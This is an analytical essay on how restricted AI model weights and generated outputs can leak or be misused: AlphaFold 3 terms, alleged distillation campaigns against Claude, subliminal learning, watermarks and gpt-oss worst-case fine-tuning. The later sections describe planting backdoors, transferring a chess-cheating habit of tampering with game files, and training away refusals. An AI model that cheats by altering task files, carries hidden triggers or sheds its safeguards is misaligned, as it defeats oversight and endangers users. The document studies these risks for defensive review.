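The first page of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* application form asks for the researcher's name, country, work email address and organisation, and for a website confirming that the organisation exists. Researchers also need a Google account to download the weights. Google decides at its sole discretion and aims to respond within two or three business days, which leaves little time for the kind of review Our Future Health's board gives each study.

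The main condition on the weights concerns their source: "You may only use the model parameters if received directly from Google". A researcher who uses a copy from a colleague at another university breaks the terms, even if Google has approved the colleague and would have approved her too. NIH's rule for generative models is looser because it lets approved collaborators share a model, while Google allows sharing only within an organisation, subject to the full terms.

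Universities have therefore had to decide what to install on their shared computers. Boston University offers the software on its computing cluster, but each user must obtain a personal copy of the weights. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* says that the university does not provide the weights so that users understand the legal limits, and it recommends legal advice for any project that may have commercial interests. Both universities help Google apply its terms, but only before the research starts.

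Google has since relaxed the terms for the code. In April 2026 the form still described a non-commercial licence, but by June the code repository, also titled Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, listed the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. A company still needs to get weights separately to run the model, and the conditions on Google's weights had not changed. The weights had not changed either, and the release notes in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold v3.0.2* state that the same parameter files work with every 3.0.x version.

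### What a researcher may do with the results

A researcher can publish, share and adapt AlphaFold 3's predictions if she states what she has modified and gives notice that further use is subject to Google's output terms. For example, CAMEO, a site that compares structure prediction services, tells users in its *Terms and Conditions* that Google's output terms apply to the AlphaFold 3 models it displays.

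The conditions therefore still apply after publication. A journal can publish a structure from AlphaFold 3 that remains off limits for commercial use, whereas a company can use the figures in a published table as it likes once a statistics service has cleared them. The restriction depends on the notice staying with the file. A notice may not bind a reader who never agreed to it, and it is even less likely to bind someone who received the file without it.

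Google also forbids using the predictions to train other structure prediction models that are "similar to AlphaFold 3". This ban probably wouldn't cover a model trained on predicted structures to estimate how well molecules dissolve, but it probably would cover one trained to predict how a drug binds to a protein. Many useful models would fall between these two, and it's unclear whether they would count as "similar".

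Google itself trained AlphaFold 3 partly on another model's predictions. Some stretches of a protein have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 3's training data did not include them, so the model tended to predict neat spirals for them. According to Google (2024), the team corrected this by training it on structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, which handled such regions well. A competitor could train a model on AlphaFold 3's predictions in the same way, without having its weights.

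The form does not mention fine-tuned weights separately, but publishing them would almost certainly break the ban on sharing. It is less clear whether the ban also covers an adapter.

Google wrote clearer rules for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how DNA regulates genes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) cover modified weights and also any model trained on AlphaGenome's weights or outputs "in order to cause that other model to perform similarly". Like UK Biobank's test for trained models, this definition depends on what the new model can do, so a distilled model counts as a derivative.

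| | AlphaFold 3 | AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Shared only within the user's organisation | Shared for non-commercial use, with the terms attached |
| Modified weights | Not mentioned separately on the form | Same as the original weights, with a notice of the changes |
| Predictions | Published with a notice of the output terms | Published with a notice of the output terms |
| Similar model trained on predictions | Forbidden | Counts as a derivative, which users may apparently share on the same terms as the weights |

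The last entry for AlphaGenome is uncertain because the summary at the top of its terms prohibits training other models except where the terms expressly permit it. Even so, a developer writing terms for restricted weights could learn more from AlphaGenome's definitions than from AlphaFold 3's. AlphaGenome's definitions name each kind of derived model and allow researchers to exchange improved versions without making them available to companies.

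### A contract in place of a reviewer

A contract can cover facts that no reviewer could find in a file. *The AI Tools Speeding Up Drug Discovery Come With Risky Fine Print* (2026), an article by the law firm Foley Hoag, describes a professor who uses the AlphaFold web server in a project funded by a biotech company. If the company gets rights to the results, the project may no longer count as non-commercial, even though the professor works for a university. The output terms also forbid any use that gives a company rights in a prediction or its derivatives. A checker who opened the professor's file would see atomic coordinates, which are the same whoever funded the work.

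But researchers have to interpret the contract themselves, and it can be unclear. The web server's terms forbid using its predictions with automated docking software, which estimates how a drug binds to a protein. In December 2024, SuhasSrinivasan (2024) asked in *Do the terms of the open-source version allow use with automated systems?* whether this restriction also applied to predictions from the downloaded model, since the model's output terms did not mention it. A second user asked the same question in January. A Google DeepMind engineer replied that he needed to consult the legal team, and the question was still open in February 2025.

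Docking is a common next step after predicting a structure, so many researchers could face this question. At an airlock, a researcher would have received a decision about her file. Under the AlphaFold 3 terms, she could wait for the lawyers, give up the analysis, or go ahead and hope that Google agreed with her reading.

An airlock could also enforce the simpler conditions. Software could block any file of weights, attach the notice to every predicted structure, and count how many structures each project had taken out. The count would distinguish 20 structures for a paper from 200,000, which might be a training set. Neither the software nor a reviewer could predict what a reader would later do with the 20. Google would still need the contract to cover that use, so the airlock and the contract would work better together than either would alone.

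The drawback is that Google, or someone it trusted, would have to run the environment and pay for the computing. At present, researchers use their own machines, and Google can approve many researchers with little further work.

### How Google might notice a breach

Each file of weights contains an identifier specific to one application for access. Google keeps the application and a record of the download, and can use them to investigate violations. If a copy appeared on a public site with its identifier intact, Google could look up whose copy it was. UK Biobank did similar tracing with its leaked records, but Google planned for it in advance.

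The identifier might point to an innocent researcher whose login a colleague had borrowed, as happened with UK Biobank's data. Someone who found it might be able to remove it, depending on how Google stores it in the file. It is also no use while the copy stays on a private computer. The form describes no equivalent mark for predicted structures, and anyone could delete one from a text file of coordinates.

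Google would have to find other breaches from what people publish. The repository asks anyone who publishes findings based on the model to cite the AlphaFold 3 paper, so a search of citations could turn up authors who work for companies. Commercial use may also come to light when a university founds a company, because investors' lawyers are likely to ask how the company obtained its results. A private company that used the predictions without mentioning them would be much harder to catch. A company that trained a model on them would also be much harder to catch, because it is difficult to prove where a model's training data came from.

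Google acknowledges in the AlphaGenome terms that "it may take some time for any breach of the Terms to become apparent". The terms allow claims for at least two years after the injured party learned of the breach or should have learned of it.

A long period for bringing claims helps a developer protect a commercial interest. A company that profits from a breach has money the developer can recover, and it usually has to patent or sell something eventually, which leaves evidence. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen more dangerous would leave no such evidence, and a lawsuit two years later would not undo the harm. Contracts like Google's therefore suit weights that a developer restricts for business reasons much better than weights it restricts to prevent harm.

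### Open models with similar abilities

Google's terms apply to its weights and their outputs. They don't stop anyone from building a similar model from other data, and the AlphaFold 3 paper described the method. Two such models appeared in 2024: Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery, and Boltz-1, from researchers at MIT.

OpenFold3 is an academic project to reproduce AlphaFold 3 and make the result open. The *OF3p2 technical report*, which covers the second preview version, calls the model the best academic reproduction to date and puts it near parity with AlphaFold 3. The team also released its training code and all the data needed to train the model from scratch. The data include a distillation set of single proteins, which the team built largely by following Google's description. Google's ban on training with AlphaFold 3's outputs did not prevent this reproduction.

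The Chinese company ByteDance released Protenix-v1 in 2026. Intelligibberish's *ByteDance's Protenix-v1 Beats AlphaFold3* (2026) reports that it outperforms AlphaFold 3 on several benchmarks and that its code and weights are under the Apache 2.0 licence. Intelligibberish is a small news site, and OpenFold3's developers were assessing their own model, so both claims are weaker evidence than an independent comparison. A model can also do well on a benchmark of ordinary proteins but badly on antibodies or unfamiliar drugs. Still, an open model can be useful to a company without being the best in every category.

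The claims are strong enough to change what Google's terms can protect. Comparing a result from the restricted model with one from an open model, as suggested for other derived artifacts, would now show little difference for many structures. A drug company that can't use a published AlphaFold 3 prediction could run the same molecules through Protenix. The terms still protect Google's exact weights and any lead the model keeps on harder problems. They also burden academics who want to work with industry, who now have a good reason to switch to an open model.

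Any lead may also shrink. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that Google DeepMind has moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work, some to Isomorphic Labs, and that nearly a quarter have left the company. Randolph (2026) writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely accomplished its task and that outside researchers were already continuing the work.

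AlphaFold 3 was easier to reproduce than many restricted models would be, because its method was in a journal and the experimental structures were in public databases. A developer that published neither its method nor its data could expect its restrictions to last longer, though other laboratories might still develop the same abilities independently.

Drug companies have begun to guard their training data rather than the models themselves. According to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, only about 2 percent of the public structures used to train AlphaFold 3 and OpenFold3 pair a protein with a druglike molecule, whereas drug companies hold thousands of such pairs. Five companies agreed to train their own versions of OpenFold3, each on about 4,000 to 8,000 private pairs. Apheris, a Berlin company, combines these versions into a shared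 model without the companies exchanging their data. The base model is open and needs no protection, but each company has to know whether a competitor could recover its structures from the trained weights. Output checkers at British secure data environments face almost the same question when a hospital asks to release a model trained on its patients' data.

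## Distillation and generated data: what a reviewer can and cannot see

In February 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic sells query access to Claude but does not release its weights, so the laboratories would have received only generated data. Anthropic's terms of service forbade this use of Claude's answers, much as Google's terms do for AlphaFold 3's predictions. But a reviewer who read the answers one at a time would probably have found no reason to refuse any of them.

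### How answers train another model

Distillation trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. For each word of the teacher's answer, the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to that word. Raising p from 10 percent to 50 percent reduces the penalty from 2.3 to 0.7. After many thousands of answers, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even in reply to questions the teacher was never asked.

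A written answer contains only the words the teacher model produced. Some query services also return probabilities for possible next words, which are much more informative. Suppose a teacher had a 70 percent chance of writing "tax" next, 20 percent of writing "duty" and 10 percent of writing "levy". The student can learn all three figures from one answer if it includes the probabilities, but would need many answers to the same question to estimate them from text alone.

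Anthropic describes what each laboratory was after:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

Exported material may look little like a copy of the model. In the grading tasks, for example, Claude scored answers against a set of criteria, and a laboratory could use the scores to reward its own model for good answers. An output checker who opened a file of these scores would see a column of numbers.

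### Why a single answer looks harmless

Anthropic's example of the kind of prompt it saw is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. A hospital manager could send the same request. Anthropic says the pattern became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

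Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases information from other companies. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

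None of this evidence is in the text of an answer, so a checker who receives one file at an airlock would miss it too, unless the secure environment kept a record of every prompt and answer. With such a record, staff could keep a running total for each project, as with AlphaFold 3's structures, and look for the same prompt across projects. They would also have an advantage over Anthropic, because a secure environment has already checked who its users are.

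Setting a limit on the total would be difficult, however. Stanford needed only 52,000 examples to train Alpaca, about a third as many as in the smallest campaign in Anthropic's report. A limit low enough to prevent another Alpaca would also stop a hospital from using a restricted model to sort 60,000 discharge letters by diagnosis. The hospital's file would be far less useful for training, because it would contain one diagnosis per letter and no reasoning. So a reviewer would have to consider what the answers contain as well as how many there are.

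### The accusations since February

These are Anthropic's own claims, and it has published little of the underlying evidence. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and used the campaigns to argue for American export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories had responded publicly. Even if every figure is right, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the laboratories' models improved as a result.

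In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives Anthropic's figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, includes a response from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian told the newspaper that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold back China's technology. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and uses it on its own models, so Tian's objection addresses Anthropic's motives more than its claim about fraudulent accounts. Alibaba had not commented.

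Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, covers further cases. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has now accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. This period overlaps with the one in the June accusation, so adding the two totals could count some exchanges twice. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, to Claude and trained on the replies. If so, they put those customers' privacy at risk as well as Anthropic's business.

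Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies, including the four above, and says they extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from several American developers' models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their support makes the accusations more credible, but the agencies may have relied partly on the same material as Anthropic, which had said in February that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities.

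### Number sequences that change a model

The campaigns were hard to spot because the answers were ordinary, but anyone reading them could at least see what a student model would learn from them. For example, a student trained on answers about coding gets better at coding. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a trait that appears nowhere in its training data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

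*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and largely repeats it. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550. A filter removes any reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. Some students answer "cat" far more often than before the fine-tuning.

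Training on any list of numbers might change a model's behavior, so the experiment needs a control. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used the same settings to train a second group of student models on numbers from a model without the preference. They counted only the difference between the two groups as transfer.

In the tests by Nief and colleagues, the effect was strong in some conditions and disappeared in others. They trained copies of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. Each training example began with a standing instruction that gave the model a name, either Qwen or ChatGPT. Before training, 8.9 percent of the model's answers mentioned a wolf. These are some of the results for students with adapters of rank 32:

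| Name in training | Name in the test | Answers mentioning a wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

A reviewer who tested the last student only under the name Qwen would have concluded that the numbers reduced its preference for wolves. The result also depended on the adapter's size. With the name Qwen used throughout, the share was 1.0 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. Nief and colleagues found no effect when they fine-tuned all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of adapters.

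Tang and colleagues disagree on that last point. They found transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that had not been trained to follow instructions. This shows that adapters aren't necessary, but not how often the effect would occur with full fine-tuning in a large commercial model.

### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If the teacher and the student start from the same weights, under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs on any subject moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the weight change that produced the teacher.

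An invented model with only two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Its answers about numbers depend on u + v, and its preference for cats depends on u alone. Both weights start at zero. Raising u to 0.10 produces the teacher, whose u + v is therefore also 0.10. The student starts with both weights at zero and is trained to match the teacher's answers about numbers. Training raises both weights equally, because they affect the answers equally, and stops when each reaches 0.05. The student's u + v now matches the teacher's, and it has half of the teacher's preference for cats, although nobody trained it on cats.

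Suppose the student is a different model in which fondness for cats depends on u − v. The same training on numbers would raise u and v by the same amount, so the fondness would stay at zero. A real model has billions of weights, and two models trained separately will usually connect numbers to animals in different ways.

Experiments support this, with exceptions. Tang and colleagues measured the share of students that developed a stronger preference than every student in the control group. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 percent did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. But the largest gain in this group was 61.1 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came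 after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language.

Sharing a base model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In this experiment, the student wrote the training text, and the teacher supplied only the probability of each possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A reviewer could have read all the training text without seeing anything the teacher wrote. In a related test, removing animal names from the probabilities greatly reduced the effect, but some transfer remained when the teacher and student came from the same model.

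### Skills and hidden triggers

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits more consequential than a fondness for wolves can pass in the same way. The team first trained a teacher to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, a task the base model got right 27.3 percent of the time. The teacher then answered 11,000 general instructions from Stanford's Alpaca project. After removing anything about letters or spelling, the team trained a student on the answers. The student's counting accuracy rose to 44.1 percent, while a control student trained on the base model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6 percent.

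Changing which weights the adapters could alter raised the student's score to 59.8 percent, compared with the teacher's 95.2 percent. Nemotron, a model with a different base, scored 9.5 percent after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, while its control scored 9.3 percent. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 percent, but it didn't learn the task from the unrelated answers.

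The team also trained a teacher to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that made it reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences, using its probabilities, replied in French to 23.5 percent of such prompts and never to prompts with a man's name or no name. A student trained on the written numbers alone first replied in French to a prompt with a woman's name after about 3.4 million examples.

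In the most worrying experiment, students learned from numbers produced by a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game files. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for the controls. These students also learned from probabilities.

Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens. They chose artificial tasks, no student matched its teacher, and they don't know why transfer was strong in some experiments and weak in others. For the French backdoor, they also kept only the most characteristic half of the teacher's replies, which a dishonest researcher could do but is unlikely to happen through carelessness.

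### What reading the file can establish

A person or a filter reading the data can find much of what a reviewer has to catch, such as a patient's name, a dangerous protocol or a table with one row per patient. But the experiments show that a student model can still learn about a subject after every mention of it has been removed.

These experiments don't show that a list of numbers gives the reader any dangerous knowledge. The teacher's trait appears only after someone trains a model on the list, usually one with the same base as the teacher. If a developer has kept its base model secret, an outsider has to train a different model, and much less seems to transfer. The risk is greater when approved users share data from fine-tuned versions of the same restricted model, or when the base is open. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open model on its discharge letters and releases 10,000 generated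 sentences about the weather. A recipient with the same open model could train on them and might pick up some of the fine-tuned model's habits. None of these experiments tested whether a patient's record could be transmitted this way. A record would be much harder to transmit than a favourite animal because it contains many exact details.

A reviewer could sometimes detect the signal statistically. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In Pythia models, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained, which means much of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. In OLMo models, only 5 to 36 percent remained, and earlier studies of larger models found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

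This is hard to spot by eye. Suppose a file contains 10,000 three-digit numbers and an unmodified model would use each of 1,000 numbers equally often. Each should appear about ten times, but chance alone would make three or four of them appear at least 20 times, so one number appearing that often is little reason for suspicion. A reviewer would have to compare the whole distribution with numbers from the unmodified model, and would still miss any signal in the order of the numbers.

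A reviewer may also not know what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as more like the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher had been told to hate the trait. Those students rarely named it as their favourite, so a reviewer who asked only about favourites would have noticed little.

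### Watermarks that survive training

A developer can mark a model's answers and later look for the mark in other models, instead of reading the content. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two equal groups before each new word, and the model slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice the mark, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words, which should make up about 50 percent of ordinary text.

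For a text of T words, of which G are favoured, the test calculates

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

If the text is unmarked, z will exceed 4 only about once in 30,000 tests. The developer can therefore choose the false alarm rate in advance, which is the method's main attraction. A student trained on marked answers may learn the same slight preference, but usually in a weaker form, so the developer needs much more text to find it. With a threshold of 4, this is roughly how much text the test would need to detect the mark 95 percent of the time, for some invented strengths:

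| Text under test | Favoured words | Words needed |
|---|---|---|
| The marked answers | 60% | 800 |
| A student trained mostly on marked answers | 51% | 80,000 |
| A student trained on a few marked answers among many others | 50.2% | 2 million |

The tester needs the key and enough answers from the suspected model, but not its weights. Collecting 80,000 words is easy if the model is public and may be impossible if a company uses it only internally. The calculation also assumes that each word is separate evidence. If the student repeats a phrase 500 times, the tester should count it once, or the false alarm rate will be far higher than one in 30,000.

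The mark works only if the developer adds it before releasing the answers. It is weak when the model has little choice of words, as with a diagnosis code or the result of a sum. It also weakens if someone rewrites the answers, mixes them with other text, or trains the student further. A positive result would show only that the student had learned from marked text. If users had posted thousands of Claude's answers on public websites, a laboratory might have collected them without opening an account.

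A watermark could help the operator of a secure environment trace a leak. If the operator used a different key for each project, it could then find out which project's generated data had been used to train a model outside. Each copy of AlphaFold 3's weights carries a similar identifier, but a student model might retain the watermark even after the original file was gone.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

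A tester who has the weights of two models can fairly easily tell whether one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because the weights of two versions of the same model match far more closely than those of models trained from different starting points. This test would help a developer find a restricted model that someone had fine-tuned and renamed. It can't find a distilled model, which may contain none of the original weights.

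To check for distillation, the tester has to compare the restricted model's answers with those of the suspected student. Suppose the two predict the same next word for 460 of 1,000 unusual unfinished sentences. This could mean that one learned from the other, or that both are good models that were trained on the same websites. So the tester also compares the restricted model with other models known to be unrelated.

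The number of comparison models limits how strong the evidence can be. If ten unrelated models each agree with the restricted one fewer than 460 times, the suspect ranks first out of 11. An unrelated suspect of the same general kind would rank first by luck one time in 11, a false alarm rate of 9 percent. To reduce the rate to 1 percent by ranking alone, the tester would need 99 unrelated models. Using more sentences makes each comparison more precise but doesn't remove this limit.

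Suitable comparison models are getting harder to find if, as NSA, CISA and FBI believe, many companies train on the same few American models. Two models trained on the same third model would resemble each other even if neither had learned from the other. The tester would also need dates or training records, because similar answers don't show which model came first.

Subliminal learning suggests another test, in which a developer gives its model a harmless, unusual preference and checks whether a suspected student has acquired it. Tang and colleagues' results give some idea of how well this might work. If the developer counted any student that beat every control, the test would have caught 97 percent of the students that shared the teacher's Pythia model, but only 19 percent of those with different starting weights and data order. Chance would usually account for no more than about 2 percent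 of that second group. A rival laboratory is likely to have its own base model, so a negative result would be very weak evidence that it had not trained on the developer's outputs.

### Making answers less useful for training

A developer can also try to make its answers less useful as training material. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the American agencies' advice. When providers suspect distillation, they can vary their answers, show less of the reasoning, reach correct conclusions by different routes, or make the style inconsistent. They can also move the suspected users to a weaker model without telling them. Anthropic says it is developing changes that would make its answers less useful for distillation without harming ordinary customers.

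These measures need no access to the student, which makes them attractive when the student is in another country. But the provider can't easily tell whether they worked, because it sees the requests but not the resulting model. To measure the effect, it would have to train its own students on both normal and altered answers and compare them. It would also need several student models, since the subliminal learning results show how much the choice of student can matter. A distiller who checks the quality of the answers might discard the altered ones.

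The harder problem is that a provider will wrongly suspect some customers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the legitimate ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 legitimate ones, so nearly a third of the people receiving worse answers would have done nothing wrong. A company might accept that if the change was slight, but a scientist who used the answers in a study could publish false results without learning why. Output checkers who change or refuse a table explain the decision to the researcher, and a secure environment that altered a restricted model's answers should do the same.

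Withholding probabilities is less burdensome and has some experimental support. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to imitate a small, randomly generated neural network, a skill the base model lacked. When a student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words, its predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher's. When a student was trained on the written words alone, its predictions explained none of the variation. But withholding probabilities would not stop ordinary distillation, and the letter-counting skill was transferred through written answers alone.

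### Training a student inside the secure environment

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* lists synthetic data among the things that can leave a secure environment, but doesn't discuss it further. The control in the letter-counting experiment could be the basis for a check. Before releasing a large file of generated answers, the operator would train two students from the same base model, one on the file and the other on the unmodified base model's answers to the same prompts. If the first student did better at a task that isn't mentioned in the file, or behaved differently in some other way, the reviewer would have found something they could not have found by reading the file.

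The operator can run this test at the airlock more easily than anyone outside, because the prompts, the fine-tuned model and the base model are all there. The effort would be reasonable for a file of 11,000 answers but excessive for a paragraph that a researcher wants to quote. The operator could keep a running total of the answers each project takes out to see when there are enough to justify the test.

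The check would find only the traits that the reviewer thought to measure, under the instructions used in the test. The reviewer would also learn little about the file's effect on other students, so a file that had no effect on the reviewer's student could still change the recipient's model. Tang and colleagues found that some versions of a model pass on a preference well but are slow to acquire one, and that swapping the teacher and the student can change the result greatly. In 13 of the 30 pairs of different models, the student acquired more of the preference from the other model than from a teacher made from its own base.

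## Testing derived weights for dangerous capabilities before release

A fine-tuned model can reveal nothing about the patients in its training data and still help someone cause serious harm. Privacy tests such as the likelihood ratio attack would miss this risk because they are designed to detect traces of individual records. A reviewer concerned about misuse has to measure what a recipient could do with the model that they couldn't do without it.

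*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) lists the methods evaluators have used so far. In automated tests, the model answers questions, often multiple choice. In red-teaming, people or other models try to get harmful help from it. In a randomised trial, the organisers give the model to some volunteers but not others, then compare how well the two groups do a task. A trial comes closest to measuring harm, but it takes the longest and has to use a harmless task in place of the dangerous one.

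The recipient can also change the model by training away its refusals or teaching it a new subject. A reviewer therefore has to test both the file in the airlock and the most dangerous version a recipient could plausibly make from it. For an adapter, this means testing it together with its base model. OpenAI ran this kind of test on its own model in 2025.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

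OpenAI does not release the weights of its leading models, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker as someone with technical skill, suitable data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. Staff trained one version only to stop refusing harmful requests, which it did with no loss of general ability. They trained other versions further in one of the two fields, using the methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

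OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the test. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

For the first question, the team compared its fine-tuned model with OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In biology it used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get out of a closed model by tricking it. For the second question, it used three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. These are the results on OpenAI's own biology tests:

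| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

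SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with web browsing. The other two open models came out too late for SecureBio's analysis.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. None of the models, including o3, could break into any of five simulated networks without hints, though Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to succeed on all five. They attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which brief specialised training doesn't fix.

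OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models without significantly advancing them. SecureBio contributed tests, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was among those who gave feedback, but OpenAI chose the attacker, ran the training, judged the results and decided to release the model. The equivalent in output checking would be a researcher approving her own table after a colleague from another university had looked at some of the cells. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned versions, so outsiders have to repeat the training to check the scores.

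### Absolute ability or the increase over public models

OpenAI's two questions correspond to two possible standards for release. An absolute standard sets a level of ability that no released model may reach. A marginal standard is based on how much the release adds to what people can already do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as how much a release increases risk to society beyond the risk from existing models and other technologies.

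The marginal standard is appealing because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is free to download. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* makes a similar point about refusals, arguing that the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are available.

But a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a reviewer approves any model that scores no more than five points above the best public one, and each new model scores three points higher than the last. If the best public model starts at 50, the tenth release will score 80, and every release will have met the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on the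 test of practical knowledge, the best models, open and closed, were all within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. Comparing these models with each other would show little added risk even if the whole group had become worrying.

With restricted weights, the reviewer also has to decide what to compare the artifact with. In this invented example, the reviewer has given every model the same worst-case training:

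| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Best public model | 50 |
| Restricted base model | 70 |
| Base model with a hospital's adapter | 72 |

A reviewer has to compare the release with what the recipient already has. The adapter adds two points for someone who already has the base model, but the merged weights add 22 for an outsider. The hospital's own training accounts for very little of that increase, so a reviewer who asked only what the hospital had changed would approve the release.

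The comparison also needs frequent updating. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that found open models consistently six to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. If this continues, weights that fail a marginal test today might pass within a year or so, though an absolute standard would still keep them in the secure environment. I would not rely on either standard alone, and neither did OpenAI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing ones, so many reviewers would have no reliable baseline.

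### When a low score means a weak test

On the long written questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20 percent. Part of the gain came from new ability, but a reviewer who tested only the released version would have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

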